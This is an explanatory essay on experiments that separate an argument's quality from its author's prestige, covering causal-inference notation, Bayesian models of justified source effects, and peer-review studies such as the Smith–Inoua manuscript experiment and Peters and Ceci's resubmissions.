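# Experiments that separate the quality of an argument from the prestige of its author

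## What an attribution experiment isolates

In an attribution experiment, researchers randomly assign each reader a version of the same text, with one author's name, another's, or none, and compare the readers' judgments. Most of the well-known examples come from peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication, but the method is also used in research on persuasion and party politics.

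An attribution experiment can separate the effect of an author's name from the quality of the paper, which ordinary acceptance records cannot do. Suppose a journal's reviewers accept 40 percent of the papers by well-known authors and 20 percent of the papers by unknown ones. Well-known authors may write better papers, which could be how they became well known. Or the reviewers may be responding to the names, accepting papers they would have rejected from somebody else. The acceptance figures would look the same if either or both explanations were true. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) raise this problem with earlier studies of prestigious countries and universities. Most of those studies found slight advantages for authors based there, but none could separate an author's standing from the quality of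 the work.

Statistical adjustment can only partly separate a paper's quality from its authors' prestige. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Association between author metadata and acceptance*, studied 5,313 borderline submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and asked whether the authors' institutions were associated with the final decision, made by an area chair. The raw acceptance rates were almost equal, at 51.2 percent for the 30 percent of submissions from the highest-ranked institutions and 51.7 percent for the rest. The researchers then paired each high-ranked submission with a lower-ranked one that had similar reviewer ratings, topic and year. Among the paired papers, the lower-ranked group had a slightly higher acceptance rate, at 53.7 percent (odds ratio 0.82 for the high-ranked papers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.00). The result changed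 with the comparison group, and it might change again if researchers could match papers on novelty or thoughtfulness, which the database does not record. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' ratings are an imperfect measure of quality and that their language models may have missed relevant features of the text.

### Source effect, content effect and interaction

Write Y(c, s) for the rating a reader would give to content c under source s. The content is the text without its byline, and the source is whatever the reader learns about who wrote it. The source effect for a given text is the change in the rating when only the name changes:

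Y(c, famous) − Y(c, unknown)

The content effect is the change in the rating when the name stays put and a strong argument replaces a weak one:

Y(strong, s) − Y(weak, s)

The interaction is the amount by which the source effect differs between the strong argument and the weak one:

[Y(strong, famous) − Y(strong, unknown)] − [Y(weak, famous) − Y(weak, unknown)]

In an invented example, four groups of readers each rate one version of an essay from 1 to 10. The inner cells of the table show each group's mean rating.

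| | Unknown author | Famous author | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak argument | 4.0 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| Strong argument | 6.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 |
| Content effect | +2.5 | +1.5 | |

The famous name adds 1.5 points to the weak argument and 0.5 to the strong one, for an average source effect of 1.0. Strengthening the argument adds 2.5 points under the unknown name and 1.5 under the famous one, for an average content effect of 2.0. The interaction is −1.0, whether calculated from the source effects (0.5 − 1.5) or the content effects (1.5 − 2.5). This means that the name helps weak work more than strong work or, equivalently, that readers distinguish less sharply between weak and strong work when they see a famous name.

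Published interactions may not be directly comparable, because conventions for calculating them differ. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012) follows the custom in experimental design of dividing by two, which would turn the −1.0 above into −0.5. Interactions also depend on the rating scale. If the strong essay had scored 9.5 out of 10 under the unknown name, no name could have added more than half a point, and a negative interaction might reflect only the scale's upper limit.

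### Why the assignment has to be random

The source effect is the difference between the ratings a reader would give the same essay under two different names, and no one can collect both. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference: a researcher can observe how a person responds to one treatment, but not how that person would have responded to the other at the same moment. The problem hardly matters for a light switch, since anyone can flick it off and on again and assume that the bulb has not changed. But a reader who has already judged an essay remembers it, so a second rating under a new name would mix the effect of the name with the effect of having read the essay before.

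Researchers therefore settle for averages over groups, and Holland's algebra shows what can go wrong with them. If a name adds the same amount to every paper, then

observed gap = source effect + (what famous authors' papers would have earned under unknown names − what unknown authors' papers earned)

In the journal with acceptance rates of 40 percent for famous authors and 20 percent for unknown ones, the gap is 20 points. If the famous authors' papers would have had a 35 percent acceptance rate under unknown names, the papers account for 15 of those points and the names for 5. If that rate would have been 22 percent, the papers account for 2 points and the names for 18. The journal's records don't include this rate.

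An attribution experiment removes the term in brackets. It uses the same text under both names, so the papers cannot differ. It also assigns the names at random, so harsh readers, experts and admirers of the famous author are as likely to land in one group as the other, and the groups do not differ systematically. Some imbalance remains by chance, but it shrinks as the groups grow. The difference between the two group means estimates the average source effect.

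These experiments treat an author's name as a cause. Experimenters can't change how famous an author is, but they can change who readers think wrote a paper, an approach that comes from research on hiring. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported an experiment in which they sent employers résumés under randomly chosen names. White-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than African American-sounding ones. Chen and colleagues point out that this experiment changed only what employers perceived about the applicant, and they define the treatment in their own study the same way, as the area chair's perception of who wrote the paper.

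Randomly assigning author names may not keep the groups of reviewers comparable if reviewers see the name before deciding whether to take part, because those who agree to read a famous author may differ from those who agree to read an unknown one. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, dealt with this by leaving the author's name out of some invitation emails, so that those reviewers saw it only on the manuscript. The comparison also suffers if readers talk to each other, because a reader who learns that a colleague received the same text under another name is no longer judging it under one name.

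An experiment with one famous author measures the effect of that author's name. To generalize to fame, researchers must either use several famous names or assume that others would have had similar effects. A name can also affect readers in ways unrelated to fame. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, show that people who learn one fact about a scenario revise their beliefs about other facts. For example, calling a country a democracy changes where people think it is located. Similarly, a byline may alter a reader's guesses about the author's university, age, gender or politics, and the measured source effect would then include the effects of those guesses as well as the effect of fame.

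### Telling a bonus from a penalty

In the table, the weak essay gains 1.5 points when the famous name replaces the unknown one. Readers may have added points for the famous author, or they may have docked points from the unknown one, and two groups of readers cannot show which. Holland stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause, so the choice of comparison is part of the result. Here the useful comparison is the same essay with no name on it. The source effect then splits into two parts:

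Y(c, famous) − Y(c, unknown) = [Y(c, famous) − Y(c, no name)] + [Y(c, no name) − Y(c, unknown)]

The bonus is the famous-name rating minus the unsigned rating, and the penalty is the unsigned rating minus the unknown-name rating. If the weak essay gets 5.5 under the famous name and 4.0 under the unknown one, an unsigned rating of 4.0 would make the whole 1.5-point gap a bonus, 5.5 would make it all a penalty, and 4.5 would mean a bonus of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.5. An unknown author who faces no penalty can't raise her own ratings by hiding her name, though she may still lose out to a famous rival who gets a bonus. To separate the two effects, Huber and colleagues included a group that saw no name, alongside one that saw a Nobel laureate's name and another that saw his little-known co-author's.

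An unsigned text is not a perfectly neutral baseline. A reviewer may recognize a research programme from the reference list and correctly guess the author, which puts them in the same position as readers who saw the name. Readers who cannot identify the author probably still imagine one, perhaps a typical contributor to the journal, so any bonus or penalty for a name is relative to that imagined author.

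### Four designs and what they can estimate

The simplest design shows every reader the same text and changes only the stated author or institution. This estimates the source effect for that text, and adding a group that sees no name separates a bonus for a prestigious name from a penalty for an obscure one. The design cannot estimate the content effect or the interaction between source and content, because the content never varies. It also doesn't show whether the result would hold for other texts. Chen and colleagues raise this concern about the study by Huber and colleagues, which used a single finance paper. Nielsen and colleagues covered a wider range of texts by changing the affiliations on abstracts in six disciplines.

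The design is hard to use on real submissions. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, note that authors would have to agree to have their paper or name altered, and that reviewers might guess the real author anyway. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* adds that journals generally forbid authors to submit a paper to two places at once, so experimenters cannot simply send it out twice under different names.

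An experiment that hides names keeps each paper's true authors and randomizes which reviewers can see them. In single-anonymized review, reviewers see the authors' names but authors do not see the reviewers'. In double-anonymized review, neither side sees the other's names. Most older papers use "single-blind" and "double-blind", which NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023) replaced out of concern that "blind" was ableist. Supporters of showing names argue that they help a reviewer put the work in context, while opponents fear that the reviewer will judge the author's past performance. Tomkins and Heavlin (2017), in *Understanding Bias in Peer Review*, describe a test at a computer science conference in which each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors and two who could not.

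This design estimates Y(c, true author) − Y(c, no name) for real papers, with real decisions at stake. It cannot measure the full source effect for a given text, because no famous author's paper ever goes out under an unknown name. Researchers can only compare how much famous authors' papers gain from showing the names with how much other papers gain, and the two sets of papers may differ in quality. If showing names makes reviewers respond differently to strong and weak papers, for whatever reason, researchers could mistake that difference for an effect of fame. Stelmakh and colleagues identify a further problem with using scores from reviewers who did not see the names as a measure of each paper's quality. Reviewers disagree a good deal, so the measure is noisy. When prestige and true quality are correlated, analysts can then attribute to prestige some of the quality that the scores missed,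 and find a bias that does not exist.

Varying source and argument strength together produces the four cells of the table above. Only this one of these designs estimates the source effect, the content effect and their interaction at once. With equal groups and equally scattered ratings, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average source effect, so researchers need four times as many readers to estimate the interaction as precisely. The design also cannot show, by itself, that argument strength changed the readers' ratings. A strong version of an essay may be longer or more technical than the weak one, and random assignment does not separate those features from the quality of the reasoning.

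An experiment can vary allegiance instead of prestige by showing supporters of two parties the same policy, credited to one party for some readers and to the other party for the rest. This design estimates how the source effect differs between groups of readers. Suppose supporters of party A rate a policy 7 when it is credited to A and 5 when it is credited to B, while supporters of B rate it 4 when it is credited to A and 6 when it is credited to B. Crediting the policy to A rather than B adds 2 points among A's supporters and subtracts 2 among B's. With equal numbers of each, the average source effect is zero, even though the label changed the ratings in both groups. Chen and colleagues prefer to test whether the name changes any decision at all, because opposite biases would cancel out in a test of the average.

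The party design cannot establish why the groups differ. The experimenter assigns the label but not the readers' party, so differences in age, education or region that tend to go with party may explain the result. Without an uncredited version, the design also cannot separate loyalty to one's own party from dislike of the other. It does not measure the effect of prestige, since neither party necessarily has more of it.

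A source effect in any of these designs does not by itself prove bias. A reviewer with an afternoon for a paper cannot rerun the analysis, and the author's record may be fair evidence about the parts the reviewer has to take on trust. Status bias occurs when prestige influences readers more than its value as evidence of quality warrants. The experiment measures how much the attribution changed readers' judgments, but deciding how much it should have changed them requires other evidence, such as how well an author's record predicts the quality of the next paper.

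## When an author's name is good evidence about an argument

A reviewer's score is an imperfect measure of a paper's quality, and on another day she might have scored the same paper a point higher or lower. If she knows that the author's earlier papers were mostly good, she will usually judge this one more accurately by taking that into account. So a rational reader can show a source effect, and the size it should have can be calculated with a few lines of algebra.

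### The justified gap between identical papers

Suppose that papers by a certain kind of author vary in quality around a mean μ, with variance V (the prior variance). The reviewer's reading of a paper with true quality q gives her a score x, which equals q plus an error. The error averages zero, has variance E and is unrelated to the paper's quality. She combines what she expected with what she read:

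estimate = wμ + (1 − w)x

The question is what weight w to put on the expectation. Her estimate misses the true quality by w(μ − q) + (1 − w)(x − q). The first part arises because this paper differs from the author's average, and the second because she misread it. The two are unrelated, so her average squared error is

w²V + (1 − w)²E

This is smallest where its derivative, 2wV − 2(1 − w)E, equals zero, which gives

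w = E / (E + V)

The weight on the prior is the reading-error variance divided by the sum of the reading-error variance and the prior variance. If quality and reading errors are both normally distributed, the estimate is also the mean of the reviewer's beliefs after she applies Bayes' theorem.

Now suppose known authors' papers have a mean quality of 1 and unknown authors' papers a mean quality of 0, with a prior variance of 1 for both. The same paper goes out once under a known author's name and once under an unknown author's name, and the reviewer's reading gives it a 2 both times.

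| Reading-error variance | Weight on the prior | Estimate, known author | Estimate, unknown author | Justified gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The gap is w times the difference between the two prior means, regardless of the score from the reading. The name should matter less when reviewers can judge the content better.

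If reviewers with an error variance of 1 rate the paper 0.8 higher under the known name, 0.5 of that is justified and the other 0.3 is status bias. A reviewer could show this bias without meaning to favor famous people. Suppose the known name makes her read more charitably, so the paper seems like a 2.6 instead of a 2. Her estimate becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.8, compared with 1.0 for the unknown author. She has counted the name twice, once in her expectation and once in her reading, which she thinks is independent of the name.

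Yes-or-no decisions make the gap harder to recognize. If a journal accepts papers with an estimated quality of at least 1.5, and the error variance is 1, a known author's paper has to read as a 2 and an unknown author's as a 3. The journal therefore accepts a paper that reads as between 2 and 3 only if its author is known. A difference in rejection rates, like the one Huber and colleagues found, can't be compared directly with the 0.5 in the table.

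The benchmark minimizes error and doesn't account for fairness. An unknown author's excellent paper gets a lower estimate than an equally good paper by a known author. Using names may improve accuracy only slightly. If half the authors are known and the error variance is 1, a reviewer who uses the names has an average squared error of 0.50, while a reviewer who doesn't see them and expects the overall average of 0.5 from everyone has an error of about 0.56. With an error variance of 0.25, the figures are 0.200 and 0.208.

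One experiment gives some support to the prediction that group identity matters less when readers can judge content better, though it tested gender rather than prestige. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, posted questions and answers on a large mathematics forum from accounts with randomly assigned male or female usernames. The forum asks users to vote on questions for being interesting, useful or well researched, and on answers for being correct. Among new accounts, questions posted under female usernames earned less reputation than those under male usernames, while answers showed no significant difference. If voters simply disliked women, both questions and answers should have earned less. But questions and answers differ in other ways too, and prejudiced voters might hold back on answers because their prejudice would be more obvious there. The researchers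 thought this kind of restraint less likely because voters were anonymous.

### Mistaken beliefs about authors

The example assumed that known authors' papers are one point better on average. Suppose they are only 0.4 better, but reviewers believe the difference is 1. With an error variance of 1, the justified gap is 0.2, but the reviewers' gap is still 0.5 because they correctly calculate it from the wrong average difference.

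Economists who study discrimination distinguish taste-based discrimination, which comes from disliking a group, from statistical discrimination, which comes from using group membership as evidence about an individual. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) add that the beliefs behind statistical discrimination may be false. They prove that sending evaluators identical applications from two groups cannot reveal why evaluators treat the groups differently. Any given difference in treatment could come from dislike, or from a belief that one group is worse on average, varies more, or has less informative applications.

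Their own hiring experiment shows how easily a researcher could pick the wrong explanation. They recruited 589 people from the United States and India to answer 50 mathematics questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each looked at 20 workers' profiles and stated the most they would pay to hire each one, knowing they would earn a cent for every question a hired worker had answered correctly. Employers offered Indian workers an average of 32.85 cents and American workers 30.71, although the Americans had scored slightly higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. When asked to guess the average scores, the employers guessed that Indians had scored 2.72 points higher, more than enough to explain the 2.14-cent gap in offers. A researcher who assumed that the employers knew the scores would have concluded instead that they had a taste for hiring Indians.

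The researchers then showed the employers the real averages, and on the next ten profiles the gap fell by about 1.07 cents, or half. They didn't ask the employers for their beliefs again, so the remaining half could reflect a preference or a belief that the employers had only partly revised. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues found that only seven of 105 empirical papers on discrimination in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018 tested for inaccurate beliefs.

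A reader who sees an author's name can make the same mistakes. She may overestimate how much better famous authors are, or underestimate her own skill at judging papers. A reviewer whose error variance is 0.25, but who thinks it is 1, will show a gap of 0.5 where 0.2 is justified. An overconfident reviewer gives the name too little weight. A researcher could distinguish mistaken beliefs from a liking for famous people by asking reviewers how good they think each group's papers are, or by showing them the authors' actual records and seeing whether the gap closes.

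Readers whose beliefs about authors are accurate in general can also misjudge the particular authors they are reading. In the mathematics forum experiment, the gender gap reversed among accounts with high reputations, where women's questions earned more than men's. The researchers attribute this to some voters who knew women faced a higher standard and inferred that a woman with the same reputation as a man must have written better posts. Something similar could happen at a journal whose editors reject more papers by unknown authors before review. The papers by unknown authors that reach reviewers have passed a stricter test, so a reviewer who marks them down because their authors are unknown is penalizing them a second time for the same reason.

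### When the argument screens off the name

In the last row of the table, the reviewer reads without error and the name gets no weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) reaches the same result in a different way. One fact screens off another when knowing the first makes the second irrelevant to the question. The essay's example is a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery. Someone who hears that it is night has reason to expect a slippery pavement, because the sprinkler might be on. Someone who already knows the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from hearing that it is night.

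For arguments and experts, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. True claims tend to have better arguments and evidence behind them than false ones.
2. Experts come to believe a claim because they have seen those arguments and that evidence.
3. Nothing else connects the experts' belief with the truth of the claim.
4. The reader has everything the experts had, and can assess it as well as they can.

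The first two premises explain why an expert's opinion is evidence at all: it is a sign that good arguments exist. By the third, it is a sign of nothing else. By the fourth, the reader already knows how good the arguments are, so

P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

Once a reader has fully assessed an argument, learning who believes its conclusion adds little. The argument can still add a lot for a reader who knows only that an expert believes the conclusion.

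The fourth premise is the one that usually fails, and Yudkowsky accepts that it never holds completely. How badly it fails depends on what the reader cannot check.

A reader of a medical trial can follow every step from the results to the conclusion without knowing whether the researchers recorded the results honestly or left out the patients who got worse. The argument on the page is the same whoever wrote it, but the author's record bears on whether its premises are true. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, model this by treating the source's reliability as a second unknown alongside the claim itself. The probability of receiving a report if the claim is true is then

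P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

and a matching equation covers the case where the claim is false. The ratio of the two probabilities determines how far the report should move the reader.

Suppose that the reader initially considers the claim 50 percent likely to be true, and that an unreliable source is equally likely to make the report whether the claim is true or false. The table shows the probability she should assign to the claim after hearing the report from a source she considers 60 or 90 percent likely to be reliable. The figures in brackets show how likely a reliable source is to make that report, first if the claim is true and then if it is false.

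| Reported evidence | Source 60% likely to be reliable | Source 90% likely to be reliable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.6, 0.4) | 56% | 59% | 3 points |
| Strong (0.9, 0.1) | 74% | 86% | 12 points |
| Conclusive (1, 0) | 80% | 95% | 15 points |

The less trusted source cannot raise the reader's confidence above 80 percent, however impressive the reported evidence, because there is a 40 percent chance that the report is worthless. An unknown author can raise that limit by publishing the raw data or having someone else repeat the study.

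The source effect in this table grows with the strength of the evidence, whereas in the earlier example it was constant. It would shrink if known authors' papers had a variance of 0.5 instead of 1. At an error variance of 1, the justified gap would then be 0.67 for a paper that reads as a 0 and 0.33 for one that reads as a 2. An interaction between source and content, in either direction, therefore doesn't prove bias.

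Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people combine source and content in roughly this way. In the first, 97 secondary-school students in Wales read short dialogues and rated how convinced the listener should be. In one dialogue, a speaker said a drug was safe because either one or fifty experiments had found no side effects. He said he had read this in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Both the source and the amount of evidence affected the ratings, the source more so. Strong evidence from a reliable source scored especially high. In the second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated their own belief in an energy drink before and after reading a strong, middling or very weak argument for it, which came from either a consumer watchdog or a spam email. The source made a significant difference only for the middling argument.

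Both results fit the Bayesian model, but finding an interaction is a weak test because the model allows the source effect to grow or shrink with argument strength. A stricter test would compare each person's change of belief with the change implied by their own estimates of the source and the evidence, but the rating scale in the second experiment was too coarse for that. A spam email also differs from *Science* far more than an obscure researcher differs from a famous one.

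A mathematical proof comes closest to satisfying the fourth premise, since everything that makes it valid is on the page. But readers miss mistakes, so the author's name can still be useful evidence after a check, though it matters less when the check is more thorough. Suppose 5 percent of known authors' proofs and 30 percent of unknown authors' proofs contain a serious error, and a reader's check catches 80 percent of errors and never raises a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the chance of a remaining error is about 1 percent for the known author and 8 percent for the unknown one. With a check that catches 99 percent of errors, both chances are below half a percent.

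An author's name can be good evidence about a technical judgment. When an experienced engineer writes that a bridge design looks fragile, the two paragraphs of reasons she gives may be a small part of what convinced her. The rest is her memory of other designs, which she couldn't write down. The same two paragraphs from a student would be much weaker evidence that the design is fragile. The engineer is also more likely to know of any counterevidence, so her failure to mention any is more reassuring than the student's. Readers outside the field may believe they have assessed an argument when they have only noticed that it reads well.

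### Own impressions and deference

Because names can be good evidence, a reader may reasonably hold two opinions about the same claim. Her own impression is what she concludes from the reasons she knows, including other people's, without giving weight to who agrees or disagrees. Her all-things-considered view is what she believes after also weighing other people's opinions. For example, she might think a proof contains a gap, but also think she has probably misunderstood it because four specialists have accepted it.

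*Independent impression*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, traces the idea to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. The entry also records an objection from the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that there is a sharp distinction between having an impression and accepting someone's word. If one person has just looked up a fact in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers doing so years ago, it isn't obvious which of them has done which. Most of what anyone knows came from other people. The distinction is still usable for a particular argument, because a reader can usually say whether she would have found it convincing without the author's name.

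The all-things-considered view is the better guide for decisions because it uses more of the evidence. But reporting only that view to other people causes trouble.

Suppose ten experts consider a yes-or-no question with even starting odds, and each expert's own impression is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. An impression in favour multiplies the odds of yes by 7/3, and one against multiplies them by 3/7. If all ten report their own impressions and seven say yes, the three noes cancel three yeses. The remaining four give odds of (7/3)⁴, about 30 to 1, or a 97 percent chance that the answer is yes.

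Now let the experts speak in turn and report all-things-considered views. The first says yes. The second also has a favourable impression and says yes. The third has an unfavourable one. She weighs two yeses against her own no, gets odds of 7 to 3 in favour, and says yes, which is the most accurate answer available to her. The fourth expert realizes that the third would have said yes either way, so he learns nothing from her answer. He faces the same sum, says yes as well, and so do the other six. (If the second expert's impression had contradicted the first's, the odds would have been even, and we can assume he would have reported his own impression.)

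The result is a unanimous panel with the evidence of only two people. The odds that the answer is yes are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84 percent. That is lower than the 97 percent from the panel that split seven to three. An outsider who took the ten yeses for independent opinions would calculate odds of nearly 4,800 to 1. None of the experts made a mistake, but from the third onward they would have answered yes whatever they had concluded from the argument.

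The same problem can arise on a smaller scale between two people. Ana studies a claim and becomes 70 percent confident. Ben hasn't studied it, trusts Ana, and adopts her 70 percent. If Ana later treats Ben's agreement as a second opinion, she will move to 84 percent by counting her own reading twice. She could have avoided this by asking Ben what he thought of the argument before he knew her view.

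Readers can also count the same evidence twice when they judge an author's reputation. If a university hired her because she had won a prize, and read little of her work itself, the prize and the professorship should count as roughly one favourable judgment of her work.

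## The same manuscript under different names

Journals usually send a submission to two to four reviewers, but for the experiment by Huber and colleagues, the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review a single manuscript and received 534 reports. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, had written the paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career research associate. Some reviewers saw Smith's name and others saw Inoua's. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42, but both men worked at Chapman University, so their institutional prestige was the same.

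The manuscript was about why markets in things people buy to resell are less stable than markets in things people buy to use. Smith and Inoua had not posted it online or presented it anywhere, so reviewers could not identify a hidden author by searching for the title. The reviewers had all recently published in one of 29 finance journals. Huber and colleagues randomized whole institutions rather than individuals to make reviewers less likely to compare notes.

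Each person first received an email with the title and abstract, and could read the full manuscript only after agreeing to review it and consenting to take part in a study. One group saw Smith's name in both the email and the manuscript, and another saw Inoua's in both. The other three groups received an email with no author's name, followed by a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

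### Who agreed to review

Of the people who answered the invitation, 38.5 percent agreed to review when the email named Smith, 30.7 percent when it named no author, and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. The eight-point increase with Smith's name was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the two-point decrease with Inoua's was not (p = 0.32).

The bonus may be less secure than its p-value suggests. The three groups whose email named no author all received the same invitation, yet their acceptance rates were 27.9, 29.9 and 35.4 percent. Chance would usually produce a smaller spread (chi-squared test, p of about 0.03). The highest of the three rates is only three points below the rate for Smith's name.

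### What the reviewers recommended

The three groups whose invitations named no author give the cleanest comparison, because a name could not affect who agreed to review. Reviewers could still drop out after opening the manuscript, but between 77 and 79 percent submitted a report in all three groups.

| Name in the invitation | Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
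|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| None | None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| None | Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| Inoua | Inoua | 114 | 51.8% | 29.8% | 14.9% | 3.5% |
| Smith | Smith | 107 | 18.7% | 29.9% | 36.4% | 15.0% |

In the first three rows, the share of reviewers recommending rejection is 43 percentage points higher under Inoua's name than under Smith's. Compared with the unsigned manuscript, the share is about 26 points lower under Smith's name and about 17 points higher under Inoua's. Both differences are statistically significant, but about a hundred reports per group are too few to establish that Smith's name had a larger effect than Inoua's.

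A recommendation to reject is serious for an author because, between 2018 and 2020, a paper that this journal sent back for revision after the first round had a 93 percent chance of eventual publication. Reviewers were also more likely to recommend accepting Smith's version as it stood. About one in five did so, compared with one in fifty for each of the other two versions.

Reviewers also rated their agreement with six statements about the paper. Roughly 20 percent agreed that the data supported the conclusions when the paper carried Inoua's name, 35 percent when it carried no name and 60 percent when it carried Smith's. Smith's version scored significantly higher than the other two on all six statements. Inoua's version scored significantly lower than the unsigned one on three: whether the information was new, the data supported the conclusions, and the figures and tables were appropriate.

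Huber and colleagues found no sign that reviewers' experience, measured by citations, changed the effect of either name on their recommendations.

### What selection did to the other two groups

About 52 percent of reviewers who learned from the invitation that Inoua was the author recommended rejection, compared with 65 percent of those who learned it from the manuscript. The researchers did not establish why. Perhaps people who care a lot about status tend to decline papers by authors they have never heard of, which leaves reviewers who care less. When Smith was the named author, recommendations did not differ significantly between reviewers who learned his name from the invitation and those who learned it from the manuscript.

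This selection hides most of the penalty for being unknown. When the invitation named Inoua, the rejection rate was only about four percentage points higher than for the unsigned manuscript. Chance could easily explain that difference, so an experiment without the unsigned invitations would have found no clear penalty.

The 17-point figure estimates how much Inoua's name changes the judgments of reviewers who agreed to review the paper without having seen his name. The four-point figure is closer to what an unknown author would gain by moving from a journal that names authors in its invitations to one that hides them throughout. Huber and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to detect a four-point difference reliably, so anonymity may still have a modest benefit.

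### One true name at a time

Experimenters who show the same paper under a famous name and an unknown one usually have to lie about at least one of the names. Huber and colleagues avoided this by using a paper that really had one famous author and one unknown author. They labeled whichever name they showed the "corresponding author", the person who deals with the journal, which leaves open whether there are others. Some journals name only the corresponding author in their ordinary invitations to reviewers. After collecting the reviews, the researchers explained the design to everyone who had submitted one.

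Leaving out a name can still mislead, since few reviewers who saw only Inoua's name are likely to have guessed that a Nobel laureate had helped write the paper. Any who did suspect a senior co-author may have been kinder to the paper than to one by Inoua alone. If so, the experiment understates the penalty for an unknown author working without a famous one.

Smith and Inoua also co-wrote the study with four others, including Stefan Palan, the journal editor who handled the manuscript. Only one of the researchers and a student assistant could see the reviewers' identities. The team registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance.

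### Published articles under invented names

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, had tested the same suspicion forty years earlier by using false names. They chose 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, each from a different leading journal. The journals rejected about 80 percent of submissions and let reviewers see the authors' names. Peters and Ceci replaced the authors with invented people at invented institutions, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months before. According to *Is Peer Review Truly Unbiased?*, All About Work's blog post about the study, they also made small changes to the titles, abstracts and opening paragraphs to disguise the articles.

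Editors or reviewers recognized three of the articles. The journals reviewed the other nine and rejected eight. Of the 18 referees who assessed those nine, 16 recommended against publication, many citing serious problems with the methods.

Peters and Ceci had no control group, so their study can't show whether the articles failed because they had lost their prestigious names. Nobody knows how often the same journals would have rejected the same articles under equally prestigious names. The original acceptances don't provide that rate, because Peters and Ceci picked only articles that had already been accepted. If reviewers often disagree, some of those articles were accepted because they happened to get favorable reviewers, and a second set of reviewers would reject many of the articles under any name.

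If reviewing were a lottery that gave every submission a 20 percent chance regardless of the author's name, the probability that at least eight of nine articles would be rejected would be 44 percent. Reviewing is presumably better than that, and published articles are presumably better than the average submission. If each article had a 30 percent chance of being accepted again, the probability of eight or more rejections would be 20 percent, and with a 50 percent chance it would be 2 percent. Unless reviewing is fairly reliable, then, the result is not strong evidence that the false names had an effect, and Peters and Ceci did not measure how reliable reviewing was.

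A better version of the experiment would have sent some of the articles back under invented names from prestigious universities. Peters and Ceci acknowledged in their reply to critics that they could also have submitted papers from low-status institutions as if they came from high-status ones. If reviewers had accepted those papers more often than before, unreliable reviewing would not have explained the whole pattern well, though some rejected papers would do better on a second try by luck.

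Even with a control group, it would be hard to say what the false names had changed. Huber and colleagues point out that Peters and Ceci changed the author and the institution together, and that the new institutions were both obscure and outside universities. A reviewer might have doubted that such an institution could run the study. Some articles may also have seemed less original than they had two years earlier, because the field had moved on.

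### Planted errors

Peters and Ceci's referees complained about the methods of articles that earlier referees had accepted. One explanation is that reviewers read unknown authors more critically and so find more faults. Kanu Okike, an orthopaedic surgeon, and his colleagues tested this by fabricating a manuscript about communication and safety in the operating room and planting five subtle errors in it. University of Washington's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*, the registry entry for the study, lists the predictions that reviewers who saw prominent names would be more likely to recommend publication, score the methods higher, and find fewer of the errors.

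Between June 2014 and August 2015, *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, which already let authors choose whether to hide their names, sent the same manuscript to two groups of reviewers. Sixty-two reviewers saw it credited to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and 57 saw it with no names. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), 87 percent of the reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68 percent of those who did not. *Does author prestige influence peer review?* (Flemming, 2016) gives a p-value of 0.02 for the difference. Because there were so few reviewers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is wide, from roughly 4 to 33 percentage points.

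The methods scores also rose, as predicted. In a 2016 Retraction Watch interview, *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities*, Okike said that ratings were about one point out of ten higher when the names were visible, and that the difference was statistically significant in seven of eight categories. But the two groups found the same number of errors.

Error counts are a useful outcome because they depend less on a reviewer's expectations than recommendations do. A reviewer who expects a paper to be good can reasonably lean towards accepting it, but still has to read it to find its mistakes. If reviewers had found fewer errors under prominent names, it would have meant that they read those versions less carefully. Equal error counts but higher ratings under prominent names suggest that reviewers noticed much the same things in both versions and judged the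 prominent authors' paper more generously.

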